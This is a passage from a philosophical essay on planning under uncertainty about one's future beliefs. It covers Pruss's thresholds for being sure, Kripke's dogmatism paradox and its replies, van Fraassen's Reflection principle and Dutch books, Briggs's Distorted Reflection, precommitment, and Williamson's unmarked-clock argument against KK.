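Pruss uses the higher figure to explain being sure of something without being certain. On his proposal, a person is sure if her credence is high enough that any perfectly rational person with that credence would be confident of staying confident, whatever inquiry came next. He includes every possible inquiry because it would be odd for a researcher to stop being sure of her hypothesis just because she got funding to test it.

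A planner usually knows more than this about what lies ahead. With a credence of 0.99, the researcher can work out that none of her usual trials could end her confidence on its own, whereas Pruss's limit only caps the chance at 10%. The limit is more useful when she cannot list what she might learn. It can also be used when a plan needs different standards for the claim and the forecast. If she wants to be 99% sure that her credence will never fall below 0.9, the same calculation requires a current credence of 1 − 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.999.

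The result assumes she is certain that she will always update by conditionalization. Pruss's proof also assumes that her information only grows, so she forgets nothing and can always tell what she has learned. The result does not cover someone who thinks a head injury might change her mind, or that she may be too stubborn to change it, which are two of Pruss's examples.

Pruss thinks that a person who is very sure of something, but less than certain, need not be sure of staying sure. Credences go up and down as evidence comes in, so someone only slightly above a threshold cannot be confident of never dipping below it. When r equals α, the guaranteed probability of staying above the threshold is zero. So the confidence principle, though correct for certainties, fails at every threshold below 1.

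Instead, Pruss proposes a series of thresholds, in which a person at each level can expect to stay above the level below it. Squaring the doubt that remains at one level gives the doubt at the next. Starting from one half, the thresholds are roughly 0.5, 0.75, 0.94, 0.996 and 0.99998. For someone who begins at even odds, reaching each further level takes about twice as much evidence as reaching the one before. For example, if two independent pieces of evidence would each raise her credence to 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, together they would raise it to odds of 81 to 1, or almost 0.99.

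The required credence rises more slowly if the threshold stays at 0.9 and only the layers of prediction increase. Applying Pruss's limit twice shows that a credence of 0.999 is enough to be confident that one will stay confident of staying confident. The student with 100 days does not meet this standard, but he would with 1,000 days. Each further layer adds another nine to the required credence, and only a credence of 1 is enough for every layer.

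### The dogmatism paradox

Pruss thinks someone who is sure can reasonably regard further inquiry as epistemically pointless, though it may still be worth doing if a mistake would have serious consequences. Saul Kripke raised a more troubling possibility in the 1972 lecture in which he also discussed the surprise exam. If the researcher *knows* that the drug works, it seems that she should decide now to ignore any evidence that it does not. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) sets out his argument, which runs as follows in her case.

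1. If she knows one thing, knows that another follows from it, and deduces the second from the first, she knows the second.
2. If the drug works, any evidence that it does not is misleading, in the sense that it leads to a false conclusion.
3. She knows that the drug works, and she knows step 2. So she knows that any evidence against the drug is misleading.
4. If she knows that a certain kind of action will lead to something she wants above all to avoid, she should resolve now not to act in that way.
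5. What she wants above all is to avoid losing a true belief or gaining a false one. Accepting evidence against the drug would do one or the other, so she should resolve now not to be influenced by any such evidence.

Scientists sometimes discard results they consider misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the physicist Robert Millikan, who measured the electron's charge from charged droplets and disregarded some that gave values far from the range he found plausible. When Gerald Holton read Millikan's notebooks in 1978, he was shocked by how much contrary data had been left out. Rachel Fraser considers it viciously circular to use a conclusion to clean up the data that support it. A defender of Millikan could reply that strong evidence can justify treating a few stray results as errors. But Kripke's argument would let a researcher discard *all* contrary results, however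 many there were.

Gilbert Harman, who published the paradox in 1973, replied that acquiring evidence can change what one knows. The researcher knows now that any evidence against the drug is misleading. Once she has such evidence, however, she may no longer know that the drug works. In that case she also no longer knows that the evidence is misleading, so she has lost her reason for ignoring it.

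Roy Sorensen explained this by examining the conditional that the dogmatist relies on. Suppose a driver knows that his car is in the car park. He therefore also knows that if his reliable colleague Doug reports seeing a car just like it towed away, the report is misleading. Doug then makes that report. According to Sorensen, the driver can't use the conditional to conclude that the report is misleading. He knew the conditional only because he knew where his car was, and once he hears the report, he no longer knows either.

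The researcher's credences show how this can happen. Before the trial, her credence that the drug will fail and the result will be negative is 0.05 × 0.90, or 0.045, so her credence that this won't happen is 0.955. If "if the result is negative, it is misleading" means only that this won't happen, she is justified in believing it at the 0.9 threshold. But most of that credence comes from the likelihood of a positive result. After a negative result, her credence that it is misleading is only 0.81.

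These figures concern justified belief in the threshold sense. Harman (1973), in *Thought, Selections*, refuses to equate belief with high credence because of the lottery paradox, but his reply to Kripke assumes only that new evidence can destroy knowledge.

In *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, Simpson (2024) denies that the researcher knows, even beforehand, that all contrary evidence would be misleading. In his example, Elena knows from her teacher that there is an exam tomorrow, but she also realises that she could not reasonably dismiss the news if her trustworthy friend Bobbie told her it was cancelled. He argues that this keeps her from knowing that *any* evidence against the exam is misleading, although she still knows that the exam will take place. This fits how sensible people think about what they know. But on Kripke's definition of "misleading", the claim that any such evidence is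 misleading follows in a single step from the claim that there will be an exam. Anyone who accepts step 1 therefore has to explain why a deduction that normally extends knowledge does not do so here.

### Deciding not to look

Kripke did not think Harman had answered him, because his own argument was about a resolution made *in advance*. Before the trial, the researcher still knows that the drug works. She could cancel the trial, or take a pill that keeps her opinion from changing, and never reach the point at which Harman's reply applies.

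*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* defends accepting Kripke's conclusion that, in one sense, someone who knows a truth and wants above all to keep it should ignore whatever counts against it. In the same sense, a sick woman who wants above all to recover should drink from the cup in front of her if it contains a cure, even if she has no idea that it does. Some philosophers hold that a person who knows a truth could work out for herself that she should ignore counterevidence only with the help of the KK principle, since she would have to know that she knows it. But rejecting KK does not remove the paradox, because people surely sometimes know that they know something.

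Another answer relies on I. J. Good's 1967 proof that a person who acts on her evidence maximises expected value by gathering more of it, if the cost is negligible. Suppose prescribing the drug gains 1 unit if it works and loses 10 if it doesn't, and not prescribing it gains nothing. Prescribing it now has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.50, or 0.45. If she first runs a free trial and prescribes the drug only after a positive result, the expected value is 0.76 − 0.05, or 0.71. She should therefore run the trial and act on a negative result, even though such a result would probably be misleading.

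Bob Beddor's *The Toxin and the Dogmatist* builds on Good's theorem to address resolutions made in advance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he adds the premise that it is irrational to intend to do what one foresees will be irrational. He compares the dogmatist to someone offered a million dollars for *intending* to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow. She cannot rationally intend to drink it, because she knows that tomorrow she will have no reason to.

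Salow (2024) argues in *Fallibility and Dogmatism* that answers based on probabilities are more drastic than necessary. If the researcher should run the trial because of a small chance that she is wrong, even though she knows she is right, then knowledge seems to do little to guide action. The alternative is to say that she stops knowing this as soon as the decision matters, which would eliminate a great deal of ordinary knowledge.

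Salow points out that she cannot justifiably believe both that the drug works and that the trial *will* make her give up that belief. At most, she can believe that it *might*. The dogmatist therefore needs a rule that covers mere possibilities, such as choosing an option if its outcome will be at least as good as the alternative's and might be better. If she skips the trial, she keeps her true belief. If she runs it, she will either keep the belief or lose it, so under this rule she should skip it.

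Whether she can ever be in this position depends on what Salow calls Preservation, the principle that a person may keep all her beliefs after making a discovery that is consistent with everything she is entitled to believe. If this principle is right, nothing she thinks she might discover can overturn her belief, and she has no reason to avoid looking. This fits many of the standard examples. Someone who reads in the *Times* that Arsenal won would stop believing it if the *Guardian* reported a loss, but she does not think the *Guardian* might report one.

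Other cases count against Preservation. Salow imagines someone who picks up a suitcase that feels like about 15 kg and believes only that it weighs between 12 and 18 kg. She might then discover that it weighs more than 17.5 kg. This is consistent with her belief, but her estimate was so far off that she should no longer be confident that the suitcase weighs less than 18 kg. Salow notes that the surprise exam is similar, because days without an exam can undermine the belief that it will be a surprise. The researcher's trial is also similar on the threshold account, because she leaves open a negative result, with a credence of 0.235, and that result would end her justified belief.

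For such cases, Salow revises the rule so that one should choose an option if one justifiably believes that its outcome would be better *if the two outcomes differ*. Skipping the trial makes a difference to the researcher's belief only if the result would have been negative. Her credence that the drug works, given a negative result, is 0.81, so she is not justified in believing that skipping the trial would preserve a true belief, and the argument for skipping it fails. The revised rule suits a planner because she can work out before the trial what she would be justified in believing after each result.

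Maria Lasonen-Aarnio has argued that weak evidence causes a separate problem. As Simpson explains, Harman's reply works only if the new evidence is strong enough to destroy knowledge. If the evidence is weaker, the person still knows both that the claim is true and that the evidence is misleading, so it seems she may disregard it. Suppose the researcher starts at 0.99 and gets one negative result, which leaves her at 0.96. If she ignores it because her belief has survived, she will be back at 0.99 when the next negative result arrives, and she can ignore that one for the same reason. No number of negative results would change her mind, although two in a row should. In reply to a version of this problem, Salow argues that weak evidence affects whether her belief is true only if more evidence follows and together they overturn it. If that happens, she may well have been wrong all along.

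Even someone who would never ignore evidence may have reason to stop collecting it. Carter and Hawthorne, in *Dogmatism & Inquiry*, consider the popular view that inquiry aims at knowledge. A traveller, Stella, knows from a timetable that her train leaves from platform 2, and this is the only question she cares about. She already has the answer, so checking the departure board can't give her that knowledge, but a misleading display could make her lose it. So it seems that she *must not* look. Brown raises the same challenge in *Knowledge, inquiry and dogmatism*. Looking might make Stella more confident or accurate, but Carter and Hawthorne want an answer that keeps knowledge as the only aim. They answer that people can know something without knowing that they know it, so Stella may be unable to tell that her inquiry has already succeeded.

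### Justification that no further truth would defeat

In his reply, Harman assumes that a person can know something even though there is evidence that would make her give it up. Some epistemologists reject this, holding that a true belief is knowledge only if no further truth would defeat its justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the corresponding condition on knowledge the "hardiness principle".

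Suppose the drug works, but a colleague has two unpublished trials that came out negative by chance. The researcher's credence that it works is 0.99, and learning of those two results alone would lower it to 0.83. On Harman's view, she can know that the drug works until she hears about the trials, but the hardiness principle implies that she doesn't know it even before then.

Knowledge of this kind would remove much of the uncertainty about one's future justified beliefs. If the researcher had it and learned only truths, she would keep her justification, and new evidence would not undermine a plan that relied on her belief. But whether she has it depends on evidence she has not yet seen. She could have it without being able to tell, so she cannot simply assume in her plans that it will last.

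The condition is also very hard to meet. If the drug works and other laboratories have run 20 similar trials, there is about a 93% chance that at least two came out negative. Learning only those two results would take her below 0.9, so on the simple version of the account she almost certainly does not know that the drug works. Yet if she plans to read all 20 reports in the order in which they were written, the chance that she will *ever* drop below 0.9 is at most 10%, by Pruss's limit. The difference arises because, on the account, any unfavourable truths can be picked out from the rest, whereas under her plan she reads the favourable results along with the unfavourable ones.

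On a more lenient version, a truth defeats her justification only if no further truths would restore it. The two negative results would be harmless, since the 16 or so expected positive ones would outweigh them. But she could know, in this sense, that the drug works and still lose her confidence for a while if the negative reports came first. If she has to decide on Friday whether to order the drug, she needs to know how likely she is to be confident then, not just that the whole body of evidence would eventually restore her confidence.

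## Expected drugs, sirens and memory loss

Pruss's limit requires a person to be certain that she will update perfectly and forget nothing for a week, and hardly anyone can be certain of that. The researcher who has to decide about the drug on Friday may have a fever by then, or may have been influenced by a persuasive salesman. She can predict what she will believe in such a state and still not want to rely on that belief.

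Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle seems to rule out this attitude. In his 1984 article *Belief and the Will*, he required that

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r,

where Cr₀ gives a person's credences now and Cr₁ gives her credences at some later time. As Briggs explains, someone who obeys Reflection treats her later self as an expert on every question. If she is sure that tomorrow she will have a credence of 0.8 in rain on Sunday, she should have that credence today. If she is unsure what her credence will be, she should follow the expectation principle.

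### Betting against one's later opinion

Van Fraassen argued for Reflection in 1984 with a Dutch book much like the one for conditionalization. Let D be the claim that a woman will have a credence of 0.8 in A tomorrow. Her credence in D is 0.5. But she distrusts the opinion she may come to have, and her present credence in A given D is only 0.2.

A bookmaker offers her two bets today. The first costs 0.80 and pays 1 if A is false, but he cancels it and returns her money if D is false. The price seems fair to her because her credence that A is false, given D, is 0.8. The second costs 0.30 and pays 0.60 if D is true, which also seems fair because her credence in D is 0.5. Tomorrow, if D has come true, he will offer a third bet, which costs 0.80 and pays 1 if A is true. Her credence in A will be 0.8 by then, so she will accept that bet too.

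| | D is true | D is false |
|---|---|---|
| The two bets about A | −0.60 | 0 |
| The bet on D | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Total | −0.30 | −0.30 |

If D is true, the two bets about A cost her 1.60 and exactly one of them pays. The bet on D makes her total loss the same whether or not D is true. That loss is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.30, by the same formula that Briggs gives for conditionalization.

She knows everything the bookmaker knows, so she could work out today that she will lose. Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher argued that she would therefore refuse the first bets, though Briggs thinks that Brian Skyrms has answered them. Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, gave up the betting argument for a different reason: he had come to think that it relied on a model of decision-making that might be too simple.

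He still found bets and trades useful for locating a problem. In one of his examples, a boy called Pierino values a block at three marbles and knows that in a year he will value a marble at three blocks. He sells three marbles for one block now. Next year he buys the marbles back for nine blocks, which leaves him eight blocks poorer. His year's enjoyment of the extra block does not offset this loss, because by assumption he was indifferent to the first trade and so had already taken that enjoyment into account.

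### Foreseen beliefs that one should not adopt

In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Rescorla (2016) notes that some philosophers reject all Dutch books with bets at different times because they find Reflection implausible. Good examples support them. In one, David Christensen imagined a drug called LSQ that gives people a credence of 0.99 that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is certain that she will take LSQ this afternoon knows what her credence will be, so by Reflection she should be almost sure now that she can fly, although taking the drug is no evidence of that.

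Ulysses faces a similar problem before he reaches the sirens. He believes that steering towards the rocks would be disastrous, but he expects to believe, while he hears the song, that doing so would lead to peace and happiness. Homer does not describe what Ulysses thinks, as van Fraassen points out, but readers tend to take the story this way. If Ulysses adopted his later opinion in advance, he would have no reason to let anyone tie him to the mast.

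Even ordinary forgetting can make it unreasonable to adopt now the credence one expects to have later. In William Talbott's example, a person is eating spaghetti and knows that she will later forget this dinner. She will remember only that she has spaghetti one evening in ten, so her later credence that she had it tonight will be 0.10. It would be absurd for her to lower her credence to 0.10 while she is looking at the plate.

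Frank Arntzenius's Shangri La example is more troubling because the traveller's memories may be accurate. The monks who escort him toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they take him through the mountains. If it lands tails, they take him by sea, and when he arrives they replace his memories of the sea with vivid memories of the mountains. The coin lands heads, and on the mountain path he is certain of where he is. But he can foresee that when he arrives, his credence that he came through the mountains will be only 1/2. He would remember mountains whichever way he came, so his memories will not be evidence for either route, and he will go back to the odds of the coin.

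Before the toss, this traveller had no conflict with Reflection, because his credence in the mountain route was 1/2 and he knew it would be 1/2 on arrival. The conflict begins when he learns something he knows he will later stop knowing. Nobody tampers with his memory on this route, and on arrival he draws the sensible conclusion from what he remembers. Still, he loses a justified certainty, which conditionalization never allows. On the path, he would pay a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if he came by the mountains, and on arrival he would sell it for 50 cents.

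So a plan can fail even when the planner expects to be sober and careful throughout. If the traveller's next step requires him to be sure of his route when he arrives, he already knows on the way that he won't be able to take that step. To stay confident in Reflection, van Fraassen has to answer cases like this as well as drug cases.

### Van Fraassen's defence without bets

In 1995, van Fraassen replaced the bookmaker with a weather forecaster. One evening the forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain. He will revise this forecast overnight by following his own manual, which will give a figure below 20% by morning whatever data come in. The 50% figure is clearly not the best available estimate of the morning forecast, and that estimate is what a listener wants when deciding that evening whether to take an umbrella the next day.

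The forecaster's record would also be worse. Suppose he announces "rain" whenever his probability is above 2/3 and "some chance of rain" when it is between 1/3 and 2/3. Take 100 days on which his methods lead him to announce "rain" in the evening and switch to "some chance of rain" the next morning. His evening announcements overstate the chance of rain if it rains on fewer than two thirds of those days, and his morning announcements understate it if it rains on more than two thirds.

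Van Fraassen's General Reflection principle, which he draws from this, requires a person's present opinion about an event to lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may have about it later. She can satisfy it with vague opinions, such as that rain is two or three times as likely as not. She can also expect to be overconfident or underconfident at times, since that only widens the range. But she cannot hold an opinion that she expects to revise in one particular direction whatever happens.

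The stricter principle of 1984 follows for someone who has exact credences, always knows what they are, and applies General Reflection to her estimates of quantities as well as to her credences. Suppose she considers a bet on A at a price of r, cancelled unless her later credence in A is r. If the bet goes ahead, she gains 1 − r if A is true and loses r if it is false. When the time comes, she will value the bet at exactly zero, either because it is off or because the price is fair. All her possible later estimates are therefore zero, and so her present estimate must be zero too. With D as the claim that her later credence will be r, this means

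(1 − r) · Cr₀(A & D) − r · Cr₀(not-A & D) = 0,

which simplifies to Cr₀(A & D) = r · Cr₀(D), and that is Reflection. The woman who dealt with the bookmaker breaks this rule. She is sure that tomorrow she will value the bet at zero, but today she values it at 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.4, or −0.30.

Van Fraassen offers two defences against the counterexamples. He calls the first the death and disability defence. Reflection does not apply to a time when a person will be dead or in a coma, because she will have no opinions then. Van Fraassen extends this to someone who is talking in her sleep or repeating what a hypnotist has planted in her mind. She may sound convinced, but her words do not express an opinion of hers.

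The second defence is about integrity. Van Fraassen imagines a scientist who rejects materialism but discovers that a dietary deficiency causes belief in it, and that his own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. Van Fraassen thinks that if the scientist is asked whether he will be a materialist in five years, he should answer that, having been warned, he will take care to change his mind only for good reasons. He may come to feel more sympathy for materialism, but he need not treat the feeling as his considered opinion. People whose chilblains hurt before rain make this kind of correction without much thought. If the condition gets worse, they predict rain only when the pain is stronger than it used to be.

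Every proposed counterexample to Reflection then fails in one of two ways. If the person will still control her thinking, she should commit herself to managing it well, and she has no reason to suspect that her later opinions will be biased in a particular direction. If she won't control it, she will have no genuine opinions, so Reflection won't apply.

This is a good answer to the scientist, who can be more careful. It is less convincing for intermediate cases such as fear, fatigue, alcohol and infatuation, which van Fraassen concedes are the hard ones. Richard Jeffrey had proposed limiting Reflection to changes of mind that the person herself considers reasonable. Van Fraassen instead defends the principle without revising it, by being strict about what counts as an opinion. This is not much help in planning an evening out, because a drunk woman who is convinced she can drive may do so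 even if her conviction is not a genuine opinion.

Maher's main example was a person who is sure that ten drinks will make him overconfident. Van Fraassen calls this unrealistic, since drink sometimes makes people gloomy or hesitant instead. But even if the person only thinks overconfidence is more likely than underconfidence, he has reason to trust his later credence less than Reflection requires.

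For memory loss, van Fraassen separately suggests that someone who ate a croissant this morning should, a year from now, have a definite opinion about how often she ate croissants around this time, but no opinion about this particular day. A completely vague opinion covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so it cannot conflict with her present certainty. That seems right if nobody ever asks her about the day. But if she has to make a decision that depends on it, she will need a figure, and the rate is the only one she has. Shangri La is even harder to treat this way, because the coin gives the traveller an exact credence of 1/2.

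### Doubting oneself without contradicting oneself

Van Fraassen thought that conditionalization implies Reflection. He concluded that Reflection was a more lenient standard of rationality and that anyone who accepted conditionalization was committed to Reflection too. Weisberg argues that neither principle implies the other. The links between them depend on implausible assumptions about how well people can observe their own minds, and he thinks they are too weak to support van Fraassen's conclusions even with those assumptions.

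The patient waiting for her infection test, whose credence should move from 0.30 to either 0.66 or 0.05, can violate Reflection without violating conditionalization, or the reverse. Suppose she expects to panic at a positive result and jump to 0.80. Her expected later credence is then about 0.36, so she violates Reflection today. But if the result is positive and she stays calm and moves to 0.66, she has conditionalized. If instead she is sure today that she will stay calm but panics when the result arrives tomorrow, she satisfies Reflection and violates conditionalization.

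If the two principles are independent, it is strange that a Dutch book seems to support both. Christensen's solution was to distrust every Dutch book whose bets are made at different times. He saw nothing wrong with holding one opinion today and an incompatible one tomorrow, just as he saw nothing wrong with two people disagreeing. Briggs replies that inference and planning require a person's earlier and later selves to agree more than two strangers would. This is surely right for plans, since there is little point in reaching conclusions in the morning if one expects to reject them for no reason by lunchtime.

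Briggs instead separates the two Dutch books by distinguishing incoherence from self-doubt. A person is incoherent if her beliefs conflict with one another, and self-doubting if she suspects that they do or will. To tell which of these a Dutch book reveals, Briggs holds fixed the bets that the person's actual beliefs support and asks whether those bets would lose in every possible situation, including ones where she would have had different beliefs.

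Suppose D is false, so the woman holds only her first two bets and loses 0.30. If D had been true and A false, those two bets would have won her 0.20 and 0.30, a gain of 0.50. She would then have bought the third bet and lost, but only because her beliefs would have been different, so that loss is not evidence of a conflict in the beliefs she actually has. By this test, a person who violates Reflection doubts herself, but she is not incoherent in the way that someone who violates conditionalization is.

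Self-doubt need not be a fault. A person who may be forced to take LSQ ought to doubt what she will believe afterwards, and she would be wrong to trust those beliefs merely to avoid a sure loss to an imaginary bookmaker. If she takes the drug and comes to believe that she can fly, that change in belief will violate conditionalization, but her accurate prediction of it does not.

### How much to discount a later belief

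Briggs keeps a restricted version of Reflection, called Qualified Reflection. Under this version, a person should follow the original principle if she is certain that she will update according to her present conditional credences and that whatever she takes as evidence will be true. Briggs derives this from the rules of probability, assuming that the person knows her own credences, that her possible pieces of evidence exclude each other and cover all the cases, and that she is certain conditionalization is the right way to update.

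Few people are certain that they will always update properly, so Briggs adds a rule for everyone else. Distorted Reflection is

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − Dᵣ.

The discount Dᵣ is the amount by which she expects r to exceed the credence her evidence would then support, averaged over the ways she might come to have credence r. If she expects r to be too low, Dᵣ is negative and she should adjust her later credence upwards.

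In the LSQ case, suppose first that no evidence could justify a credence of 0.99 that she can fly. Her discount is then 0.99 minus her present credence. Subtracting the discount from 0.99 gives her present credence, so the news that she will soon believe she can fly should not change it.

Briggs also considers a version in which real evidence could justify the belief. For example, God might announce to her that she can fly. Suppose the chance of such an announcement is 1 in 1,000 and her credence that she can fly is 0.001 without it. If the chance that she will take LSQ is 1 in 100, then learning that she will have a credence of 0.99 should raise her present credence only to about 0.09. If the chance of taking the drug is 1 in 10,000, it should rise to about 0.90, because her future credence is then much more likely to come from the evidence than from the drug.

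Maher's example of a magician called Persi requires a smaller discount. You are 90% sure that Persi knows how a fair coin landed, and he is so eloquent that you will become certain of whatever he tells you. If he is going to say "heads", there is a 90% chance that he will be reporting what he knows, a 5% chance that he will be guessing correctly and a 5% chance that he will be guessing wrongly. Your discount is therefore 0.05, and your present credence in heads, given that you will be certain of it, should be 0.95. Briggs gets the same figure if Persi speaks faster when he is guessing and you are going to ignore this clue.

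An unreliable person does not always need to discount their future beliefs. *Reflections on reflection* (Green and Hitchcock 1994) defends Reflection with the example of Rational Joe, who knows that he sometimes misjudges his evidence but expects to overrate it as often, and by as much, as he underrates it. His expected errors cancel out on average, so he obeys Reflection. Briggs points out that this is something of a coincidence. It depends on Joe having no useful information about how he will go wrong, and most people have noticed at least some of their own habits of error.

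Distorted Reflection is only a theorem of probability, true of anyone with coherent credences. Like Bayes's theorem, it breaks a difficult estimate into parts that are easier to judge. She still has to estimate how likely she is to be drugged and how often Persi guesses, and an error in either estimate will make the discount wrong too.

### Telling impairment from learning

The most damaging mistake would be to discount a change of mind she ought to welcome. Luc Bovens described a scientist at a small-town university who believes he has strong evidence for a ground-breaking hypothesis. He knows that most scientists in his position come to doubt such discoveries within three months, and that they are justified in doing so. According to Briggs, if he expects true evidence that isn't misleading, and expects to respond to it properly, then Reflection applies and he should lower his credence now,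 even if he feels he should stand by the hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives. If he protected his present opinion against that evidence, he would be behaving like Kripke's dogmatist.

Sometimes it is unclear which kind of change to expect. Briggs imagines an agnostic who is considering a PhD at William James University, where all the professors think that people may choose what to believe. The agnostic expects to come to believe in God if she goes. If she sees the university as a threat to her judgment, she should disregard the belief she would acquire there. If she thinks it would teach her to notice evidence that she now misses, she should treat the later belief as an expert's. If she expects some of both effects, she should partly discount the belief, as with Persi.

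Huttegger provides a partial check on such judgments. He shows that a single larger model can represent several sets of possible later credences as results of conditioning if and only if the present credence is a weighted average of the credences in each set. Suppose the patient can choose between her blood test, which will leave her credence at 0.66 or 0.05, and a scan, which will leave it at 0.90 or 0.10. Her present credence of 0.30 is a weighted average of either pair, so she can regard both as ways of learning. If she expects a visit to a faith healer to leave her at 0.60 or 0.80, she cannot coherently regard the visit as a way of learning, because no weighted average of those two values is 0.30.

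This defends Reflection as a test of whether an expected change could be learning, a more modest role than a rule for every foreseeable change of mind. But a change can pass the test without being learning. A pill that leaves the patient's credence at 0.10 or 0.50 with equal chances also gives an average of 0.30, though it teaches her nothing about her health. She still has to ask where the new credence would come from.

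Reflection has a natural counterpart for changes that make a person's judgment worse. Someone who has forgotten something, or is still confused from a drug, should defer to what she believed before, if she can find out what it was. The spaghetti eater who later comes across her own diary entry should again be nearly certain that she ate spaghetti. The general principle, which covers both earlier and later beliefs, is that a person should trust whichever of two states of mind she regards as superior. This explains why people keep diaries and archives, and it gives a planner a reason to write down what she expects to forget.

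It is hard to decide which state is superior when a person first gets worse and then learns something. Suppose the researcher forgets half of this month's results and afterwards reads a new report. Her earlier opinion was formed without the report and her final opinion without the forgotten results, so neither deserves her full trust. She would have to work out what she would have believed if she had read the report and forgotten nothing. In the Shangri La case, the difficulty is that the traveller cannot find out on arrival what he believed on the way. A letter written during the journey would help him only if the monks were unable to forge one.

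### Binding the later self

A discount is most useful for decisions that a person makes now. It can guide her later decisions only if she is still willing to apply it then. Persi's listener can work out today that she should give heads a credence of 0.95. But after talking to him she will be certain of heads, and she may think today's calculation was needlessly cautious.

Suppose someone then offers her a bet in which she wins $1 if the coin landed heads and loses $100 if it didn't. Today she would value the bet at 0.95 × $1 − 0.05 × $100, or −$4.05, but once she is certain of heads she will see it as a free dollar. She should resolve today never to risk more than 19 times what she could win or, if she can't keep to such a rule, leave her money with a friend.

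If she leaves the money with a friend and cannot bet at all, she also misses a good bet. Persi's report really is good evidence, and by today's standards an even bet of $10 on heads would be worth $9 to her. It would be better for the friend to hold the money and apply the rule, allowing the even bet and refusing the other. Ulysses' arrangement is similarly selective, because the ropes keep him from steering the ship but he can still hear the song.

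A person gains nothing by acting on a later belief that will be worthless, so someone who is going to take LSQ should have someone else lock the balcony door. The traveller to Shangri La will have a credence on arrival that is reasonable for someone in his situation. But he should still not leave himself free to sell the ticket for 50 cents when he arrives, because he knows now that it is worth a dollar. He can ask a friend outside the city to keep it until somebody he trusts can confirm which route he took.

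Whether to bind oneself also depends on how likely the impairment is. The researcher who arranges for a colleague to overrule her on Friday will be glad she did if the salesman has charmed her, but she will regret it if she has spent the week reading sound new trials that her colleague hasn't seen. A good arrangement therefore depends on what changed her mind. For example, her colleague might overrule her only if she changes her mind after the dinner and can't point to a result that would have persuaded her beforehand.

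### Planning around one's conduct and making excuses for it

These precautions require a person to predict her own behaviour, and such a prediction can become an excuse. Van Fraassen takes up Stuart Hampshire's idea that people sometimes know what they will do because they intend to do it, not because they have inferred it from evidence about themselves. In van Fraassen's example, a man proposes marriage, and the woman answers that she fully intends to marry him and that, statistically, 78% of people with that intention go through with it if nothing outside their control prevents them. He may believe all of this and still feel that something is wrong, because she has treated her intention as evidence for a forecast and stopped speaking as someone who is making up her mind.

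Van Fraassen takes a second example from Jean-Paul Sartre's discussion of bad faith. A new friend turns out to have been lying. When confronted, he cheerfully admits that he is a liar, that lying is wrong and that he could do better, then adds that he is going to carry on. He may well be right about what he will do, but he presents his future lies like the weather, as something for other people to adapt to, even though he says he could do otherwise.

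Neither example makes it wrong to predict one's own bad conduct. Suppose a woman knows that after a dinner with several bottles of wine she will feel able to drive home. If she leaves her car keys behind for that reason, she is taking responsibility for her future conduct. If she takes the keys and advises her friends to stay off the roads because she will be driving drunk, she is evading that responsibility. She makes the same prediction in both cases, but in the second she treats her drunk driving as settled when she could still prevent it.

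If the researcher has to attend the dinner and knows that the salesman usually persuades her, it is sensible to let a colleague make Friday's decision. But if she could decline the invitation, it is odd for her to hand over a decision that is her job on the grounds that she is bound to go and give in. Before handing it over, she should ask which parts of the forecast depend on choices she still has to make.

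Van Fraassen's integrity defence is strongest here, because she can decide how to treat her own inclinations. But if she has resolved to take good care before nine such dinners and failed to after eight, her resolution is weak evidence that she will do so this time, however sincere it is. A colleague who knew her record would not rely on it, and neither should she. She can make the resolution again and still let the colleague decide, just as someone can make a sincere promise and still offer collateral.

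Van Fraassen allows for failures of will. A person may expect that she could manage her opinions rationally but will give in to the temptation not to, as people do when they cheat on their taxes. He suggests that she then needs second-best advice, and compares this with ethics, where there ought to be no poverty, but if there is, people ought to help the poor, and if they won't, they ought at least not to exploit them. The researcher should ideally judge the drug on the evidence, whatever the salesman says. If she won't, she should stay away from him until she has decided, and if she won't do that either, she should at least not sign the order herself.

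## The unmarked clock, where one cannot tell what one has learned

A person can be sober and careful, forget nothing, and still have reason to distrust what she will believe after a single glance. *Very Improbable Knowing* (Williamson 2013) describes a clock with a round, unmarked face and one hand, which can point in any of a fixed number of evenly spaced directions. Suppose there are 60 positions, numbered 0 to 59, and that Ann, the visitor who looked up at the tower clock, now sees this face from across a square. At that distance she cannot tell neighbouring positions apart, so she is reliable only if she allows for an error of one position either way. If the hand is at 17, she learns only that it is at 16, 17 or 18. If it is at 18, she learns only that it is at 17, 18 or 19. She knows this about her eyesight before she looks.

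### Williamson's argument against KK

Cohen presents Williamson's argument that Ann's kind of knowledge conflicts with KK, the principle that if you know something, you know that you know it. Here is the argument for the case where the hand is at 17.

1. After looking, Ann knows that the hand is not at 0.
2. She knows that if the hand were at 1, she could not rule out 0. So she knows that if she knows it is not at 0, it is not at 1 either.
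3. By KK, she knows that she knows it is not at 0.
4. From steps 2 and 3, she knows that it is not at 1.
5. The same reasoning takes her from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and finally to the conclusion that she knows the hand is not at 17.

The hand is at 17, and nobody can know a falsehood. Williamson rejects KK, the principle that if one knows something, one knows that one knows it, as he did in the case of the pupils who glimpsed a distant calendar.

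The same failure appears when we list the positions each glance leaves open. Ann knows a claim if it is true at every open position. With the hand at 17, the open positions are 16, 17 and 18, so she knows that the hand is at one of these. If it were at 16, she would not know this, because 15 would be open too. Since she cannot rule out 16, she does not know that she knows it. Williamson shows that KK fails in a model of this kind exactly when openness is not transitive. Here 17 leaves 16 open and 16 leaves 15 open, but 17 does not leave 15 open.

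Ann can even know something while thinking that she probably does not know it. Her credence is spread evenly over positions 16, 17 and 18, and she knows that the hand is at one of them only if it is at 17. Her credence that she knows this is therefore 1/3. With a finer scale and a margin of h positions either way, this credence is 1/(2h + 1), which is less than 0.05 for a margin of ten.

Williamson extends the argument to rational belief, and it also works for justified belief in the threshold sense. When the hand is at 17, Ann has credence 1 that it is at 16, 17 or 18, so she is justified in believing this at the 0.9 threshold. If the hand were at 16 or 18, her credence in the same claim would be only 2/3, and she would not be justified. Her credence that she is justified is therefore only 1/3, so JJ fails along with KK.

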